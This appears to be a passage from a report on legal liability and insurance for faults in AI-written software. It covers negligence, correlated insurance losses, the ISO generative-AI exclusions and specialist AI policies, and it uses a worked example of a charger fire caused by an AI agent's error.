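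The opposing argument is that a company that knows errors are inevitable can't claim it didn't foresee them. Suppose a company ships 500 AI-written components a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still containing a dangerous fault after the company's checks. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 39%. The company can't predict which component will fail, but negligence usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A defendant that cites the impossibility proofs also gives evidence that it knew it had to check for errors.

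The proofs help companies less than the papers' titles suggest, because they don't show that a model had to get this sensor's unit wrong or that nobody could have noticed. Even if the agent's mistake was unavoidable, the company could have heat-tested the charger before selling it.

For the same reason, the European defense for undiscoverable defects offers little protection. It depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, not whether the developer could have avoided creating it. The directive's preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes.

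Evidence that hallucination rates depend on training could weaken the model provider's position further. An American claimant could present a model that abstains more often, such as Gemini 4 Argon, as the reasonable alternative design. The provider would reply that such a model also gives fewer correct answers. And in the EU, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

Still, an error isn't negligent just because it was foreseeable. Car makers know that some of their cars will be in fatal crashes, and software firms have always known that human programmers make mistakes. The firm's knowledge affects how much checking it has a duty to do. If AI-written code fails more often than human code, or its errors are harder to see, review that was adequate for human code may not be enough.

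In negligence, the inevitability of some errors can excuse those that remain after reasonable checks, but it strengthens the case against a firm that skipped the checks. Under strict liability it excuses almost nothing, because liability doesn't depend on how careful the manufacturer was. In the example above, the dangerous faults left in the charger after testing carried an expected loss of €500. A manufacturer that sells 10,000 chargers can cover that loss by adding five cents to the price of each, whereas under negligence alone the homeowner would bear the full cost of the fire.

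The wholesaler can't rely on strict liability to recover its loss, so the warning that a model makes mistakes matters most when it negotiates the contract. If it accepts a liability limit of €80,000, it will bear most of a large loss itself unless it can insure against that loss.

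## Can the risk of AI-written software be insured?

Insurers cover some losses from AI-written software, but many have applied to exclude such losses from ordinary policies, and specialist policies have low limits. Better models would make claims rarer, but the insurers' main difficulty would remain, because one faulty model could cause claims at thousands of firms at once.

### What makes a risk insurable

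An insurer collects premiums from many policyholders and pays the few who have a loss. To set the premium, it has to know roughly how often losses occur and what they cost. It also has to be able to afford the largest possible loss, and losses at different policyholders have to be mostly unrelated.

Insured firms still need a reason to take care. In the battery charger example, a €2,000 heat test would reveal a mistake that has a 1% chance of being present and would cost €5 million. If insurance covers the whole €5 million, the firm saves €2,000 by skipping the test. Insurers call this moral hazard, and one remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. The test is worth paying for only if the firm's deductible is above €200,000, since 1% of that is €2,000. A small firm might not survive such a deductible, so an insurer may prefer to make the test a condition of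 cover.

Insurance for AI-written software works only if the insurer can check how risky each customer is. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how little insurers can see of their customers' models, uses and controls. If an insurer can't tell which firms are riskier and charges them all the same price, the riskiest firms have the most reason to buy.

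The insurance industry usually tests insurability against nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the industry's think tank, found that generative AI violated three and strained five more. Two of the violations concerned the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information. CSIS gives the third as the average loss in one passage and as the frequency of losses in another.

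### Why shared failures matter more than the error rate

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer pays ten claims a year on average. If the firms' failures are independent, the number of claims typically varies by about three either way, and the insurer would see more than 20 in a year less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose all the firms rely on one model, which fails for everyone at once in one year out of 100. The average is still ten claims a year, but all 1,000 claims in a century come in that one year. They cost $1 billion, while premiums equal to the average loss raise only $10 million a year.

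Most real cases lie in between. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of claims typically strays from its average, is

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of a claim, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' claims, from 0 to 1.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that a second firm has a claim if the first does | Average claims a year | Standard deviation |
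|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 99 |

Selling four times as many policies halves the variation in an insurer's claims relative to the average if failures are independent, but makes almost no difference if the correlation between failures is 0.1.

The insurer needs capital to pay claims in bad years, and investors expect a return on it. If firms fail independently and the insurer has to be able to pay 20 claims, it needs $10 million beyond its premiums. If investors want 8% a year, that adds $800 to each firm's $10,000 share of the average loss. If all firms fail together, the insurer needs $990 million beyond its premiums, which adds $79,200 per firm. A large insurer could charge less, because the same capital also backs its policies against storms and fires.

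Nobody knows how correlated losses from AI-written software would be. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, worries that a model provider's mistake could turn into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Conventional software already failed this way in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass an entire defective batch and cause thousands of identical claims.

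Many coding errors are probably close to independent, since an agent's mistake about a sensor's unit at one firm doesn't make an error at an accounting company more likely. But a faulty model update or an AI-written flaw in a popular library would affect many firms at once. Using models from several companies only partly reduces this risk, because different models invent some of the same package names.

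### Which policy covers which failure

Three kinds of business insurance could cover faulty AI-written software.

| Policy | Main losses covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property | The charger sets fire to a kitchen |
| Errors and omissions | A client's financial loss from a firm's work or software | The accounting program pays invoices twice |
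| Cyber | Break-ins, data theft and the cost of recovering from them | An agent installs malware under a package name it invented |

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. The software firm's contract caps its liability to the wholesaler at €80,000, so the firm's errors and omissions policy won't pay more than that. The other €220,000 of the wholesaler's loss is uninsured unless the wholesaler has suitable cover of its own.

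*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the American law firm Fenwick, explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than the technology involved. A company can hold several policies and still have a loss that none of them covers. If a malicious package disables the charger's temperature cutoff and someone is burned, the cyber insurer may refuse to pay because cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury, and the general liability insurer may refuse under its own exclusion for AI.

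Until recently, few insurance policies mentioned AI. An insurer that covers an AI-related loss only because the policy doesn't mention AI is providing "silent AI" cover, a risk it never priced. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a business may not find out that its insurer disputes the cover until it makes a claim, or may wrongly assume it has no cover and never claim. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

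### The ISO exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording on which most American general liability policies are based. Since January 2026 it has offered insurers optional amendments, called endorsements, that exclude generative AI.

| Form | Policy it amends | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
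| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms share a definition of generative AI that clearly covers coding agents. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines it as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including "text, images, audio, video or code".

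CG 40 47 could therefore remove the software firm's cover for the charger fire. It could also remove the manufacturer's, because the wording doesn't require the policyholder to be the one who used AI. A manufacturer may not know that its supplier's programmers used an AI agent. None of the three forms affects the wholesaler's claim, since general liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial losses.

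ISO is also writing exclusions for AI agents specifically, which Verisk confirmed in July 2026, according to CSIS.

### How many insurers use them

Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, notes that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all have put them into policies. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. By April, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and W.R. Berkley had all filed either the ISO forms or their own versions. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

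The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that it found 4,078 state filing records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states adds at least 40 records to the total. Because the count is of filing records and not policies, it doesn't support the headline published a few weeks later, Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The count also leaves out insurers that don't have to file their forms with the states, so the exclusions may be more widespread than it suggests.

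The number of policies that now exclude AI is unknown. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

### Errors and omissions policies

For most software firms, errors and omissions insurance matters more than general liability, because faulty software usually costs clients money without hurting anyone. These policies have no standard wording for AI. Fenwick reports that some insurers exclude AI-related errors or refuse to cover liability for AI outputs, while others add explicit cover for listed AI risks. If a loss isn't on the list, a policy with explicit cover can protect the firm less than one that doesn't mention AI. Some insurers cover AI losses but pay at most a small fraction of the policy's overall limit for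 them.

W.R. Berkley's exclusion is the broadest, and it applies to errors and omissions policies and to two kinds of insurance that protect managers. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints the wording, which removes coverage for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions (Jones Day, 2026), so it could cover ordinary sales forecasting software.

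Because of the word "alleged", the wholesaler could endanger the software firm's cover just by claiming that AI wrote the faulty rule. A well-advised wholesaler might leave AI out of its complaint, since it wants the insurer to pay.

Other insurers have moved the opposite way. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Chubb's guide for buyers, *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, says that a model's hallucinated advice may still be an errors and omissions loss. A software firm therefore can't tell what is covered from the type of policy, and has to read the definitions and endorsements.

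### When a person edited or approved the code

A person handles most AI-written code before it is used, so insurers and policyholders can disagree about whether a loss "arises out of" AI. American courts often read that phrase broadly, requiring only some causal connection. But they also tend to read exclusions narrowly, interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, and make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies. In July, Insurance Journal found no leading case on the new exclusions.

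The insurer argues that the agent wrote the charger's cutoff of 140 and that there would have been no fire without that number. *What construction companies should know*, by the large insurance broker Gallagher, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job and loses cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to.

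The software firm would reply that the fire arose out of its own decision to ship an untested charger. An engineer approved the code, human programmers also confuse units, and the finished charger contains no generative AI. If the exclusion applied regardless of human approval, it would cover almost any modern software.

The strength of each side's case would depend on what the agent contributed:

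| How the wrong cutoff got into the charger | Insurer's case |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote it and an engineer approved it unread | Strong |
| An engineer rewrote the code but kept the agent's number | Fairly strong, because the error came from the model |
| An engineer chose the number and the agent only tidied the code | Weak |
| An engineer wrote the cutoff and the agent wrote only the display software | Very weak, because the agent's work played no part in the fire |

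Different policy wording could change what is covered. Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026) cites the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers on exclusions for losses traced to a system's autonomous output rather than an employee's actions. Under such an exclusion, a loss might still be covered if a person had actually reviewed the output.

The logs that would help a firm defend itself in court can also show its insurer exactly which lines an agent wrote.

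### Policies written for AI

Several companies now sell policies that cover AI explicitly. They differ mainly in what triggers payment.

Munich Re has sold aiSure insurance since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system's measured performance misses the target. One policy covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself.

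Armilla sells policies backed by insurers at the Lloyd's of London market and prices each one based on a technical review of the system. The limits are $25 million per customer and $5 million per model, according to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. The policy can cover other people's financial losses from hallucinations and agents' mistakes, as well as damage to their property. The list doesn't include bodily injury, so the policy might not pay for a homeowner's burns, even if it pays for damage to the kitchen.

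When Armilla's cover for AI errors launched, a single mistake was not enough for a payment. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a newspaper report reposted by Armilla, gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Armilla's current description still includes a procurement agent that falls below an agreed accuracy, but it also includes a chatbot that invents a refund policy, and it mentions no threshold for that case. A buyer would have to check the policy itself to see what triggers a payment.

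The difference is crucial for engineering because one error in a program can be disastrous. Suppose an agent writes 500 components, the agreed accuracy is 98%, and only the charger's cutoff is wrong. The agent's accuracy is 99.8%, so a policy that pays only when average accuracy falls below the agreed level would pay nothing for the resulting €5 million fire. Such a policy is better suited to a chatbot that answers thousands of similar questions.

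**Testudo**, which launched in January 2026, covers legal claims made during the policy period. It covers financial loss, bodily injury and property damage from AI outputs, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I". Testudo doesn't audit its customers. Its co-founder told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from general facts about the business, the application and the underlying model. It planned to insure businesses that use other companies' AI systems, but not AI developers or vendors that sell their technology as a service. The coding-tool vendor would therefore need another insurer.

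AIUC offers up to $50 million in insurance coverage per customer. It tests AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and its customers include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs.

These limits are small for a large company, but if one failure affected forty customers insured for $25 million each, the insurer could face $1 billion in claims. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for AI risks.

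None of these sellers publishes a price list, and public evidence on claims is scarce, so buyers can't easily tell whether a premium is fair or how readily the insurer pays. Contractors have even fewer options. Trades Coverage found no standalone product on the state-regulated market that replaces the coverage that the ISO forms remove. Large firms can set up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers its own parent. This helps them budget for losses, but the group still bears all of them unless the captive buys reinsurance.

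### Are broad exclusions justified?

Insurers have good reasons to want to exclude AI from their policies. Lam argues that an insurer can accept a risk only for a premium that matches it, and that some insurers would refuse to cover a customer at all if they couldn't exclude AI. An insurer that underprices the risk of a failure that affects many customers at once could also become unable to pay its other policyholders.

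Insurers followed the same course with hacking, which they first covered by accident, then excluded, and later insured separately. But that doesn't guarantee that today's AI exclusions will lead to good cover. Dedicated cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. CSIS also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to improve their customers' security.

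The growth in lawsuits is a weaker argument for excluding software. American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but most AI lawsuits have been about issues like copyright, privacy and discrimination. The losses CSIS cites range from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, and none of its examples is a claim over faulty AI-written code.

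John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Doyle called for a more careful discussion of how AI changes risks and how losses accumulate, and described claims so far as "very limited". His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI only changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in broad cover, but the charger example shows that the problem is real.

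Chubb's guide similarly calls AI a multiplier of risks that insurers already cover, although Chubb is among the companies that filed exclusions. Insurers could also cover AI on condition that the customer manages it well, as *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes.

The case against broad exclusions is stronger for AI-written software. Broad exclusions remove coverage for ordinary independent mistakes, which insurers know how to pool, as well as for the shared failures that insurers can't afford. An exclusion or a lower limit just for a single model failure that hits many policyholders at once would address the real danger and leave the charger fire covered.

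### The data insurers would need

To price cover for AI-written software, an insurer would need to know how much of it customers ship, how often it leads to claims, and what those claims cost. It would also need to know which model and version wrote the code, and how the code was tested and reviewed. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants and found that most answers were based on opinion, partly because insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI.

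Standard cyber questionnaires don't fill this gap, because they cover controls such as passwords and virus scanners, which can't establish that a temperature limit is right. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies AI risk data to insurers, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents for the year to March 2026. No standard security control would have helped in 92% of them, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026).

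An insurer needs about 400 independent claims, or a year's records from 40,000 firms, to measure a 1% yearly claim rate to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. If better models reduced the rate to 0.1%, it would need records from 400,000 firms. Claims can arrive years after the software ships, so the models that wrote the code would be obsolete by the time the insurer had enough data.

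Past claims are even less useful for estimating the risk of shared failures. If such a failure has a 1% chance each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years of records contain none. Insurers would have to estimate the risk from how many customers depend on each model, and from tests of whether different models make the same mistakes.

CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modeled on the one for aviation safety, and licensed organizations that would check how companies control their AI systems. Records of near misses would be especially useful for software, because a bug that a test catches produces no insurance claim.

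### Would a lower hallucination rate bring cover back?

A lower hallucination rate alone would probably not restore broad cover. Hallucinations cause only some of the faults in AI-written software, and the ISO exclusions depend on whether AI was involved, not how often it errs. The example of 1,000 firms shows how little a lower rate helps if the same failure affects many firms. The table gives the yearly price per firm for $1 million of cover, before the insurer's running costs. For the lower claim rate with independent failures, the insurer keeps enough money to pay five claims.

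| | 1% chance of a claim | 0.1% chance of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Firms fail independently | $10,800 | $1,320 |
| All firms fail together | $89,200 | $80,920 |

A tenfold fall in the claim rate cuts the price of insurance by 88% if failures are independent, but by only 9% if they all happen at once. Regulators might let an insurer hold less capital against a simultaneous failure if it became rarer. EU rules, for instance, base capital requirements on surviving a one-in-200-year loss. The price would then fall further, but the insurer couldn't pay everyone if the simultaneous failure happened.

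Private insurers could cover the independent errors and cap what they pay for any one shared failure. For losses above the cap, CSIS suggests a government backstop like those the United States created for nuclear accidents and terrorism. A backstop for AI would be harder to design, because a faulty model can cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator, and somebody would have to decide which losses came from the same fault. It would also weaken the incentive to take care unless insurers and their customers still paid a substantial share of the losses.
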